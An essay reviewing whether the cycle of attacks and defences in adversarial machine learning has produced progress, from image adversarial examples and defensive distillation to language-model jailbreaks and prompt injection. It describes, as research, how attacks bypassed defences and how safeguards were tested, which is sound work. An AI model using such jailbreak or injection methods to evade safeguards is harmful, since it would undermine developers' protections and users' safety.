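# Has the cycle of attacks and defences in adversarial machine learning produced cumulative progress?

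## The cycle of attack and defence, and the terms needed to judge it

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to build systems that withstand them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference vocabulary published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes these attacks as exploiting the statistical, data-based nature of the systems. The system has learned a rule from examples, and the rule works on ordinary inputs. The attacker looks for inputs on which it fails, and can find them even if the program has no bug in the usual sense.

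Since about 2013, much of the field has moved in a cycle in which one team publishes a defence, another team breaks it, and a new defence follows. Researchers disagree about whether this has produced cumulative progress. Some think the cycle has been largely unproductive. Others think it produced lasting knowledge even when the defences were broken, and still others blame the problems the field chose and the kind of work it rewards. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people using "progress" and "robust" to mean different things, so both terms need careful definition.

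### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) uses the standard illustration, a photograph of a panda. When an attacker adds a faint, calculated pattern to the photograph, an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories) labels it a gibbon with high confidence. Most methods calculate the pattern using the model's gradient, which measures how the output would shift if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and change the image in the direction that makes the wrong answer more likely.

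CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures of airplanes, cats, trucks and seven other kinds of thing. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so a computer stores the picture as 3,072 numbers. A common rule in the research keeps the change small by allowing an attacker to alter all 3,072 numbers but none of them by more than 8, which researchers write as 8/255. A value of 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136. The limit of 8 is about 3% of the brightness range, and a person comparing a picture of a cat with the altered version would usually see the same cat.

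Even so, a single picture has roughly 10^3,780 permitted variants, because each number has 17 possible settings (up to 8 steps down, up to 8 steps up, or no change). Nobody can check them all, which is why it is so hard to tell whether a defence works.

### Threat models and robust accuracy

The figure of 8/255 is a perturbation budget (usually written ε), the largest change the attacker may make to an input. It is part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide whose nine authors include both builders and breakers of defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence itself. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one (a targeted attack). An attacker with white-box access can see the model's internals, while one with black-box access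 can only send inputs and read outputs. The limit on changes depends on the task. For example, someone hiding malicious software from a detector needs the altered file to still do its damage, but not to look similar to the original.

Without a threat model, the claim that a classifier is robust is either untestable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. If a defence is claimed to work only up to a certain budget, an attack that exceeds that budget does not break the defence, though it may show that the defence has little practical use. The threat model must also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that Carlini and colleagues take from cryptography. Under this rule, the defender may keep secret only something like a key, which is easy to replace and which an attacker cannot extract by sending queries.

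Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when each input is attacked within the budget. For a model f, a test image x with true label y counts towards robust accuracy only if f(x′) = y for every x′ whose values all lie within ε of those of x. Suppose a model classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, and attacks within the budget then make it misclassify 4,000 of those 9,000. Its ordinary accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is at most 50%.

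The "at most" is needed because the definition covers every permitted x′, while the tester has tried only the ones that some attack found. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that running attacks gives an upper bound on robustness, and only a proof gives a lower bound. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is. Attack success rate, a related figure, is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. It describes one attack against one model, so a low rate can mean a strong model or a poor attack.

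One way to reduce this overestimate of robustness is to run several attacks on each image and count the model as fooled if any of them works, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) recommended in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) ranks models with AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardized benchmark of adversarial robustness.

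A fixed bundle of attacks is also limited, because defenders can tune their models to it. Static evaluation tests a defence only against attacks that existed beforehand. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence, after the defender has settled every detail, and is restricted only by the threat model. *RobustBench* accepts results from adaptive attacks because defenders might tune their models to the fixed bundle.

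### From spam filters to language models

The cycle is older than its best-known examples. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied how a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a simple spam filter while leaving it readable. At the time, spammers were misspelling suspicious words and padding their messages with innocent ones. In 2005 they began to put the text inside attached images. Filter makers responded with fingerprints of known spam images and software that reads text in pictures. Spammers then covered the images in random noise, and filter makers trained classifiers on the look of the images instead. Spammers and filter makers were strangers with money at stake, whereas in the academic cycle that followed, researchers mostly develop both the attacks and the defences.

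Image classifiers became the main subject after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that an imperceptible change to an image could alter a neural network's prediction, and that the same altered image often fooled other networks, including ones trained on different images. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that much simpler linear classifiers have the same problem. They also introduced a quick way to generate adversarial examples, which made adversarial training practical. In adversarial training, a model learns from attacked inputs that are generated afresh as training proceeds.

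The literature then grew very fast. In late 2017, Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on countermeasures and related questions from the previous two years. The researcher Nicholas Carlini's running list of adversarial-example papers had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announces a continuation of the list.

From about 2022, attention moved to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its developer trained or built it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests to one system. Prompt injection works against the user rather than the developer. Someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. Developers protect their products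 with safeguards, a term that covers refusal training, filters, monitoring and measures against abusive accounts. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that these attacks are harder to define, defend against and measure than small changes to pictures.

### One turn of the cycle: defensive distillation

A single defence shows how the cycle works in practice. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a change in how a classifier learns. The last step of such a network, the softmax, turns a raw score z for each category into a probability:

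p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and raising it makes the probabilities more nearly equal. The method first trains a network at a high temperature. That network then relabels its own training pictures with probabilities, so a handwritten 7 that looks a little like a 1 might be labelled "60% seven, 40% one". A second network with the same design learns from these softer labels at the same temperature and is then used with T set back to 1. The team expected the second network to be smoother, meaning that its output would barely change when a pixel changed, leaving an attacker with hardly any slope to follow. The slopes shrank by factors of up to 10^30.

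To test the defence, they used an attack from their own earlier work that changes a few pixels by a large amount. They took 100 images from each of two datasets and tried to push every image into each of the nine wrong categories, making 900 attempts per network. Distillation at T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary accuracy dropped by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature they tried, so the defence appeared to have almost no drawback.

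In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner reported in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a slightly modified version of the same attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. They had started by asking why the original attack failed. Training at T = 100 makes the network produce raw scores about a hundred times larger than usual. When T is set back to 1, these scores push the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer's arithmetic rounds the slope to zero. The adversarial examples still existed, but the attack could no longer use the slope to find them. Researchers call this side effect gradient masking, meaning that a defence hides the slope without removing the adversarial examples.

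Meanwhile, the defenders added another static evaluation. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, a note dated 19 July 2016, that their method also stopped a second known attack, reducing its success rate on MNIST from 88.03% to under 1.5%. There is no reason to doubt these figures, but they had little bearing on what an attacker who knew about distillation could do.

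The longer paper that Carlini and Wagner released in August showed that distillation did not stop stronger attacks. They built three, one for each common measure of distance: the number of pixels changed, the overall size of the change, and the largest change to any one value. All three use gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation that trains neural networks. They compared many possible objectives and chose one that still gave a usable slope on a distilled network. The attacks succeeded on 100% of the images tested, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. A separate test did not use the defended network's slopes. Adversarial examples made on an undefended network also fooled the distilled one, and always did so when the undefended network misclassified them with high enough confidence.

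When Carlini and Wagner reran the old attack, its success collapsed as the temperature rose, just as the defenders had reported. The original measurement replicated, but the failure of that attack did not show that the model was robust. Distillation did have some effect. On CIFAR-10 it raised the average overall change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong category from 0.33 to 0.60, on a scale where each value in the image runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the image, though, 0.60 comes to about three brightness steps out of 255 per value, which is still very hard to see, so their verdict of "marginal value" seems fair.

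Within a year, Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that defensive distillation "can now be evaded", named the two ways it had failed, and proposed a variant that could mark suspicious inputs as outliers. Unlike with the original, they tested the variant against one of the new optimisation attacks and used substitute networks to check for gradient masking. They also reported a range of attack settings at which evasion still worked, and called their evaluation preliminary.

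### Why attack and defence are unequal

Defending a model means making a claim about every permitted attack, including those nobody has invented, while an attacker needs only one input that works. Carlini and colleagues call robustness "a negative goal" for this reason. Ordinary testing helps little. In their example, a system fails on one random input in a billion, so a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker searches for it deliberately.

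A successful attack within the threat model permanently refutes the claim it targeted, but a failed attack supports the defence only in proportion to the effort and skill behind it. A certified defence doesn't depend on such evidence, because it comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the output.

Cryptographers face the same inequality, since a cipher must withstand every eavesdropper, yet Goodfellow and Papernot observe that defenders in cryptography seem to have the advantage, given reasonable assumptions. The inequality therefore does not mean that defenders must lose. In their account, machine learning lacked theory. Finding an adversarial example means solving an optimisation problem, and mathematicians can say very little in general about the solutions, so a defender has trouble arguing that no such example exists. In 2017 they considered it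 an open question which side would eventually have the advantage.

Robustness also comes in degrees, which can be easy to miss when a defence is called "broken". An attack that lowers a model's measured robust accuracy from 60% to 50% and one that lowers it to zero both refute the published figure, but only the second leaves no measured robustness. The number of broken defences is therefore a poor measure of the field's progress.

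### What "progress" can mean

At least four different things go by the name of progress here:

- Models resist attack better. Robust accuracy at a fixed budget rises, and stays up when capable people attack the model adaptively.
- Researchers test defences better, so that false claims fall sooner or never reach publication.
- Researchers can explain the weakness better: why adversarial examples exist at all, and why they carry over from one model to another. Work on this continues, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).
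- Deployed systems are safer, in the sense that making a product do harm costs an attacker more time, skill or money.

These do not always occur together. Defensive distillation added almost no resistance to attack, but breaking it produced attacks that later researchers could use as a test, and a specific account of how a weak defence can look strong. A company can make its product safer by closing abusive accounts while the model remains as easy to fool as before. A more robust classifier of small images may never protect anyone.

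Carlini has affirmed progress in understanding robustness but denied progress in adversarial machine learning for language models. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) looked back on the paper that defeated distillation and was struck by how far the field had come in five years. It had gone from knowing nothing about what robustness means to understanding it, though solving the problem had proved really hard. Four years later he co-wrote the position paper by Rando and colleagues subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". They accept that the older image problems were well defined, but say that even those remain largely unsolved. They argue that with language models, researchers can no longer say precisely what a successful attack is.

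## The case that the cycle has been unproductive

The most pessimistic reading of the cycle comes from people who took part in it. Its best-known holder is Carlini, who estimated in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview from early 2025, that his papers had probably broken more defences of image classifiers than everyone else's put together. Pieced together from his talks and essays, and from papers by people who share the view, the argument goes like this:

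1. The simplest version of the problem is still unsolved after a decade. The attacker may make only tiny changes to a picture, and a five-year-old would still recognise the cat, but the best classifiers often don't.
2. New defences keep failing for reasons that researchers already know, so breaking them teaches the field little.
3. The field has moved on to language models without solving the image problem, and the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.
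4. There is therefore little reason to expect that more of the same work will help.

Carlini came to this view in stages, and the early versions were a good deal more hopeful.

### Carlini's statements from 2019 to 2022

In Carlini's 2019 talk *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, one slide lists six conferences from 2016 to 2018 and marks the defences published at each as broken, with the qualifier "mostly" for one conference and "some" for another. He then replaced the first four verdicts with lessons learned: gradient masking, the choice of attack objective, the transfer of adversarial examples between models, and obfuscated gradients. For 2019 he put three question marks. He told the audience to measure progress "by how much we learn; not by how much robustness we gain". By that measure, the field had done something worthwhile, though less than he had hoped.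 But obfuscated gradients are a form of gradient masking, so by 2018 the lessons were already starting to repeat.

Carlini's main complaint in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020) was that defences kept failing in the same way. He and three colleagues had spent two months attacking thirteen recent defences. He had expected the answer to the title's question to be "undeniably", but they broke all thirteen, often because of gradient masking, as with the defences he had studied two years earlier. The defenders knew about this failure and argued at length in their papers that they had avoided it. Carlini wrote that "there isn't some new deep lesson to be learned".

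The essay also records that ten of the thirteen teams had at least tried an adaptive attack on their own defence, an improvement on earlier teams, which had often shown only that existing attacks failed. Carlini ended by saying he did not know whether defences were improving.

This essay is the main support for the second step of the argument, but it also gives some reason to doubt that the cycle has been unproductive. A defence can fail for a known reason only if somebody has already found the reason. The thirteen failures suggest that the knowledge existed, but that the people building defences either didn't have it or couldn't apply it. That is a failure of the field, but it doesn't mean the field had learned nothing.

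Carlini's 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* opens by asking the audience to imagine that someone has a new algorithm for generating pictures, first in 2014 and then in 2022. The slides of a sister talk, *Machine learning is becoming less dependable* (2022), name the two papers behind the comparison. The 2014 paper introduced generative adversarial networks, which produced small, blurry images. The 2022 paper described a system that could turn a written description into a photorealistic picture, such as a corgi in sunglasses riding a bike in Times Square. Carlini then asks the audience to imagine that someone has found a flaw in the robustness of neural networks, first in 2013 and then in 2022. He shows the two results side by side, followed by a sad face, suggesting that robustness research had progressed much less. He had made a shorter version of the comparison in 2019,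 in which image generation pulled ahead in only three years.

The comparison does show that robustness did not improve along with the rest of machine learning. OpenAI's 2025 announcement *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* makes the related point that larger models do much better at most things, but size alone has not made them robust.

The comparison with image generation is weaker as evidence that the research was wasted. People judge an image generator by its typical output, usually with nobody trying to make it fail, whereas a robust classifier has to be right on every permitted variant of a picture. The slides also compare attacks rather than defences. If the perturbation budget stays the same, a successful attack will look much the same in 2022 as in 2013, whether the attacker can fool the model on every picture or on only a third of them, so the side-by-side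 pictures would not show even a large rise in robust accuracy. Cryptography, which Carlini turned to in the same talk, is a fairer comparison because it also faces opponents, and it has made much more progress than adversarial machine learning.

After complaining that "we can't stop publishing defenses that are broken by undergrads", he asked whether this meant the field had made no progress and answered "Obviously not." He thought researchers had become very good at evaluating defences, with the qualification "if you try hard". Certified robustness on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was the result that surprised him most. He wrote his much warmer retrospective on the distillation attack in the same year, so the crisis he had in mind was compatible with the field having learned a lot.

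### The warning to people working on language models

The later statements are for a different audience. In 2024 Carlini spoke to alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to behave as intended, and presented his own field as a warning. His *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* defends the first step of the argument most fully.

He pointed out that the image problem should have been easy to get right, because testing a defence is nearly automatic. An attacker can use gradient descent, the method used to train the model, to alter the picture instead. This doesn't work on an ordinary compiled program, where people have to find the bugs one at a time. Even so, the accuracy of a defence from that year's leading security conference fell from 92% to 5% when he changed one character of the attack code.

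Carlini anticipated the objection that any field looks bad if judged by its weakest papers, so he plotted the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 over time. Accuracy rose in roughly a straight line up to 2020, and extending that line would have given about 90% by 2024, but progress levelled off. He suggested that defending against an attacker who sees everything and can change any pixel might simply have been too hard.

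His advice was to make sure the adversarial-example problem is not part of the problem you are trying to solve, "because if it is, you're going to lose". He also thought language models would be worse in one important respect. He said he could tell within two days whether a new image defence worked, but he didn't think anyone could do that for a language model.

Similar verdicts appear elsewhere, though their strength varies. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) call robustness one of the few stubborn problems in AI "where progress has been limited". The accompanying announcement quotes Carlini as saying that the field "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". In his 2024 talk, Carlini used nearly the same line but ended it with "very limited progress on this one small problem", which is much easier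 to defend. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR AI describes "only modest progress".

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) write in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that the development of defences "has stalled" and that the field seems no closer to securing AI applications "beyond additional training". The exception is significant because they also describe adversarial training as the simplest way to measurably improve robust accuracy. They mostly blame unrealistic assumptions about attackers and defenders, which is a separate complaint about the problem researchers chose to study.

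### "Getting harder" becomes "not making any progress"

Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, develop the third step most fully in a position paper. They give a reason for each of the three ways in which language models are supposed to be worse.

The problem is harder to define for language models because there is no natural limit on how far an attacker may change the input. With images, the right answer depends on the input, so swapping a cat for a dog is not an interesting attack, and researchers limit how far the picture may change. A forbidden answer is forbidden whatever the question was, so researchers generally let the attacker type anything. The problem is also harder to solve because text comes in separate units, and gradients are a poor guide to which word to swap. When the paper first appeared, people writing attacks by hand still found stronger ones than automated methods did,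 so defenders had no reliable way to search for the worst case.

Evaluation suffers because researchers usually use another language model to decide whether an answer is harmful. If a defender uses the same model as a filter and blocks every answer it marks as harmful, the defence will get a perfect score, even if the model misses half of the harmful answers.

The claim that the problems are "harder to solve" is probably the least secure of the three. Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, not be right about everything. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. When someone raised a similar point after Carlini's 2024 talk, he agreed that text might turn out to be easier to defend, since it has far fewer possible inputs than images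 do, but he worried that nobody would be able to tell.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* came out in 2025 and became *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The change replaced a description of the problems with a judgement on the work.

Rando and colleagues changed only one phrase of their abstract between the 2025 version of the paper and the one they presented in 2026. They first cautioned that another decade of research "may fail to produce meaningful progress", and the later version has "may be failing to produce" instead. The change turns a warning about the future into a tentative claim about the present. They still describe progress on the image problem as "slow" rather than absent, and the abstract contains no new evidence about language models that would explain the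 change of title. The new title is much stronger than the text, so the text is the better guide to their position.

### The proposed remedy

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues give a similar account but put more of the blame on how researchers worked. They say researchers concentrated on improving a target number and neglected rigorous, standardised evaluation. This encouraged improvised defences that looked effective until someone tested them properly, and most contributed "little measurable progress". Schwinn and colleagues think research on language models is heading the same way, with vaguer goals.

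They propose breaking the broad aim of making language models resist attack into simpler sub-problems whose results other people can measure and reproduce. Researchers would use public leaderboards and proxy objectives, which are easier to score than harm itself. Rando and colleagues recommend much the same for work that aims at scientific understanding. For example, a restricted version of the jailbreak problem might let the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length. Rando and colleagues make an exception for papers that expose a clear and immediate danger in a real product, which they consider useful even when nobody can define the harm exactly.

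Both groups are in effect asking for something like the 8/255 rule for language models, which would make little sense if a decade of work under that rule had achieved nothing. Schwinn and colleagues can reply that poor evaluation spoiled the work on images, and that a simple problem with good evaluation would go better. Rando and colleagues can't give that reply as easily, because they accept that their restricted problems might stay unsolved too. They recommend those problems anyway because researchers could at least measure progress, compare methods and build on earlier results. An unsolved problem can provide those benefits, and the image problem seems to have provided some of them. Judging by their advice, Rando and colleagues value the earlier work more than the new title suggests.

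### Does "no progress" follow from "unsolved"?

A problem can be unsolved and still be closer to a solution than it was, so the lack of a solution doesn't by itself show that the cycle has been unproductive. In a 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Carlini said that adversarially trained image models have an accuracy of 50%, 60% or perhaps 70% under the kind of attack they were trained on. He called this "much bigger than 0", which is roughly the accuracy of an ordinary model under attack.

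He then gave the attacker's view of the same number: if the model is right 70% of the time under attack, an attacker can try four times and will probably succeed once. He is right if the attempts are independent, since the chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%. But this assumes that the attacker can move on to a different picture after each failure. If only one particular picture will do, and no permitted change to it fools the model, trying again gains nothing. "Unsolved" is therefore much closer to "useless" when attackers can choose among many targets and retry easily than when they can't.

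For language models, the argument depends on the distinction between average-case and worst-case security. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may well be harder to attack than older ones, but describe this as progress against average-case weaknesses. They say that worst-case security has "barely improved", since most models still produce harmful output under attack. For example, if a developer cuts the share of known jailbreaks that work from 10% to 1%, the average case is ten times better, but the worst case is unchanged as long as a skilled attacker can still find a new jailbreak.

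The distinction is sound, and the worst case may be what matters for a system that could help someone cause a catastrophe. But if worst-case security means that no successful attack exists, a model either has it or doesn't, and saying that there has been no worst-case progress only repeats that the problem is unsolved. Robust accuracy avoids this difficulty because it is scored image by image, so a partial gain raises the score. Researchers have no agreed equivalent for jailbreaks, which is perhaps the best reason for the restricted problems that both groups propose.

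The fourth step is a forecast, and the plateau is its best evidence. If thousands of papers have stopped moving the number, a few thousand more of the same kind probably won't move it much. The plateau is weaker evidence about work of a different kind. In his 2022 talk, Carlini previewed a result comparing six years of specially trained robust networks with a single diffusion model, a type of image generator, and clearly implied that the diffusion model did better. If so, a useful advance came from people who were not working on robustness, and nobody could have predicted it from the record of earlier defences. Carlini's CIFAR-10 plot is another reason to be cautious about extending trends in this field, because the line that looked steady in 2020 was badly wrong four years later.

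## The case that the cycle has produced lasting knowledge

The opposing view has no advocate as prominent as Carlini, though some of its best evidence comes from his work. Its supporters make four claims: a few defences survived years of attack and improved, researchers learned how to test defences, they ruled out whole families of ideas by breaking the defences based on them, and the results now help to protect real products. These claims aren't equally strong, and a person can accept some without the others.

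### Some defences survived

In *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, Carlini described how attacks had defeated thirteen recent defences, then told his audience that "not everything is broken". He named adversarial training and certified defences as exceptions.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its modern form. They wrote the defender's task as a single problem:

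min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the set of numbers that training adjusts, δ is a change to the picture x, and S is the set of all changes within the budget. The loss L is high when the model is wrong about the true label y, and E is the average over pictures. The attacker looks for the change that makes the loss as high as possible, and the defender adjusts the model to reduce that worst-case loss. This makes attack and defence parts of one problem, so a stronger attack also gives the defender better training examples.

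Nobody can solve the attacker's half of the problem exactly, so the method depends on how close a practical attack comes to the exact solution. Mądry's group used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step up the slope of the loss and pulls the picture back within the budget. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of five pictures, and the runs ended at different altered pictures with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack using only the slope would do much better, conceded that isolated worse cases might exist, and invited everyone to attack their networks.

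Many people tried to break the group's CIFAR-10 model. By the time of *RobustBench*, the best and second-best attacks on it differed by only 0.03 percentage points, whereas a better attack on defensive distillation had eliminated all of that defence's apparent robustness. The top entries on the leaderboard were "still variants of PGD adversarial training", with improvements such as extra data and averaging of the network's weights. One group proposed a method, others failed to break it, and others improved it, which is about as clear a case of cumulative progress as the field has.

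The surviving defences have serious limits. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training scales poorly to large models, doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack and reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, while the proofs typically cover only changes too small for a person to notice. *VanillaBench* found that the gap in ordinary accuracy between robust and undefended models is smaller for the newest robust models than for early ones, but still substantial. Mądry's group wrote in 2017 that "secure neural networks are within reach", which now looks premature, but their narrower claim that adversarial training gives real resistance to a defined class of attacks has held up.

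### Researchers learned how to test a defence

Biggio and Roli urged designers to simulate attacks before releasing a system instead of waiting for attackers. Practice moved in that direction. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reported that almost no defences had faced adaptive attacks from their own designers in 2017, a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020.

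"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" reports successful attacks on all thirteen defences it examined, so more testing had not meant adequate testing. But when Tramèr and colleagues contacted every team before publication, all but one accepted that the attacks worked, and the remaining team never replied. Every team had also released its code or supplied it on request. A field that can settle disagreements this way has a shared standard of evidence, and it would struggle to accumulate knowledge without one.

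The attacks needed no new techniques, and Carlini later showed a slide quoting a reviewer who criticised the paper for this. But careful testing has spread unevenly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve recent language-model defences, although the original papers for most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero.

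### Do broken defences rule anything out?

The argument from elimination is that a broken defence is a negative result, and that enough negative results narrow the search. The argument is strongest when a defence fails for a reason that applies to many others. Once researchers understood gradient masking, they had reason to distrust any defence that only hid the model's gradients, including defences that nobody had yet proposed.

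*RobustBench* has turned a lesson from earlier defences into an entry rule for its leaderboard. It excludes classifiers whose gradients with respect to the input are generally zero, classifiers that use randomness when making a prediction, and classifiers that run an optimisation loop for every prediction. The paper explains that such defences, unless they come with a proof of robustness, often hinder attacks without making the classifier much more robust.

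The rule is weaker than a refutation, and it comes with a promise to relax it if someone finds a reliable standard test. Randomness also turned out to be useful. Randomised smoothing, a certified defence, classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. It is one of the methods that survived, even though other randomised defences were broken.

Many breaks rule out much less than a whole family of defences. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, tested a defence that plants a weakness in a classifier so that attacks will drift towards it and leave a recognisable trace. The defence had detected earlier attacks almost perfectly. Within two and a half hours, Carlini used gradient descent with a well-chosen objective to build an attack that the defence never detected, even at a setting where it wrongly flagged 10%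 of ordinary pictures. He wrote that breaks of this kind leave "few generalizable lessons other than that one particular idea does not work". Even the conclusion that the idea does not work may go too far, because the defenders added randomness and more layers to their design, and Carlini did not test the new version.

Tramèr and colleagues likewise deny having shown that the techniques behind the thirteen defences "hold no merit whatsoever". Schwinn and colleagues go further and reject the argument, saying that the improvised defences of the past gave later work no solid foundation. I think they are right about isolated breaks. The number of possible defences is effectively unlimited, so ruling them out one at a time does little to bring researchers closer to one that works. They are less convincing about gradient masking, where researchers found a general reason why defences failed.

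A general reason helps only if people act on it, and the claim that they do is the weakest step in the argument. One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps the strongest signals in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to a picture make the output jump. Its designers intended this to hide the slope, or gradient, from attackers. They published it two years after Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had broken seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients.

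Biggio and Roli complain that researchers working on deep networks rediscovered phenomena that spam and malware researchers had already explored. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues proposed repeatedly retraining a spam filter on simulated attacks, which Biggio and Roli consider "not very different" from adversarial training, the field's most successful defence. A rough version of that defence was therefore available a decade before most of the field took an interest.

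To test whether elimination works, someone could compare the share of new defences that relied on an idea before and after researchers published a general reason for its failure. The test should use the share because the literature grew so quickly that the raw number could rise even while most people were abandoning the idea. It should also group defences by mechanism rather than by name, since rounding the input and adding noise can both hide the slope. A new version that gave and tested a reason why the old attack should fail wouldn't count as a relapse. If elimination works, the share should fall close to zero within a few years and stay there as new people enter the field.

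Such a count could start from Carlini's list, to which Waseda University had added 2,806 papers by September 2026, though the list includes attacks as well as defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models can break published defences, offers a way to sort them. It used a simple text classifier and a language model to find candidate defences, checked them by hand, and collected 51 implementations. Where an attack on one defence would very probably have broken several others, it aimed to include only one or a few of that type. The near-duplicates were of little use for the benchmark, but a test of elimination would need their number and dates.

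*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) suggests a related check. It accepts that researchers in a young field may reasonably favour attacks while they map the threats, but says the gap between attack and defence papers should then narrow as the field matures.

### Has the research helped to protect real products?

Several people who test language models for a living think the products have improved. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, said "there's definitely been real progress", although the team had still broken every model it tried. Kolter, in *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems*, listed robustness to jailbreaks among the areas where recent work is making progress. According to the host's summary in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI and has worked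 on robustness for a decade, was until recently "fairly bearish" about defences against misuse but is now relatively optimistic that careful deployment can contain misuse.

Safer products support the case only if the research helped to make them safer. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to effort and investment, such as separate classifiers that watch for harmful conversations, and sees little sign that models resist jailbreaks better just because they are smarter. But a company could have done some of this work without the academic literature.

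Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) cites both the 2019 testing guide and the study by Tramèr and colleagues to explain why static tests are not enough. The Gemini team therefore attacked its own defences adaptively. Researchers also took some of this knowledge into industry themselves. In Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, Matt Fredrikson traces Gray Swan, a company that tests models for leading developers, to more than a decade of research that he and Kolter did at Carnegie Mellon University. They sell this testing, so they have an interest in its reputation.

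Anthropic has gone through one round of the cycle within the company. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screened a model's answers for harmful content, resisted universal jailbreaks well, but further testing found two broad kinds of attack that still worked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version that uses much less computation and refuses fewer requests. It can examine both sides of a conversation, which makes some disguised requests easier to recognise. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new version has the lowest attack success rate of any approach the company has tested. Finding the weaknesses led directly to a better defence, perhaps because the people who found them and the people who repaired them had the same goal.

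Credit is harder to assign for the OpenAI experiments in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, which tested reasoning models, models that work through a problem before answering. In one task, a model had to answer an arithmetic question and ignore an accompanying passage that an attacker had written to make it answer 42. The attack's success rate often fell towards zero as the model spent more computation on reasoning. More reasoning helped less reliably against harmful requests, because attackers could often find a wording that the rules did not clearly forbid.

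The researchers did no adversarial training for these tasks. They let the models reason for longer, which also improves the models' ordinary work. Adversarial machine learning supplied the attacks and the way of measuring them, but most of the defence came from outside the field.

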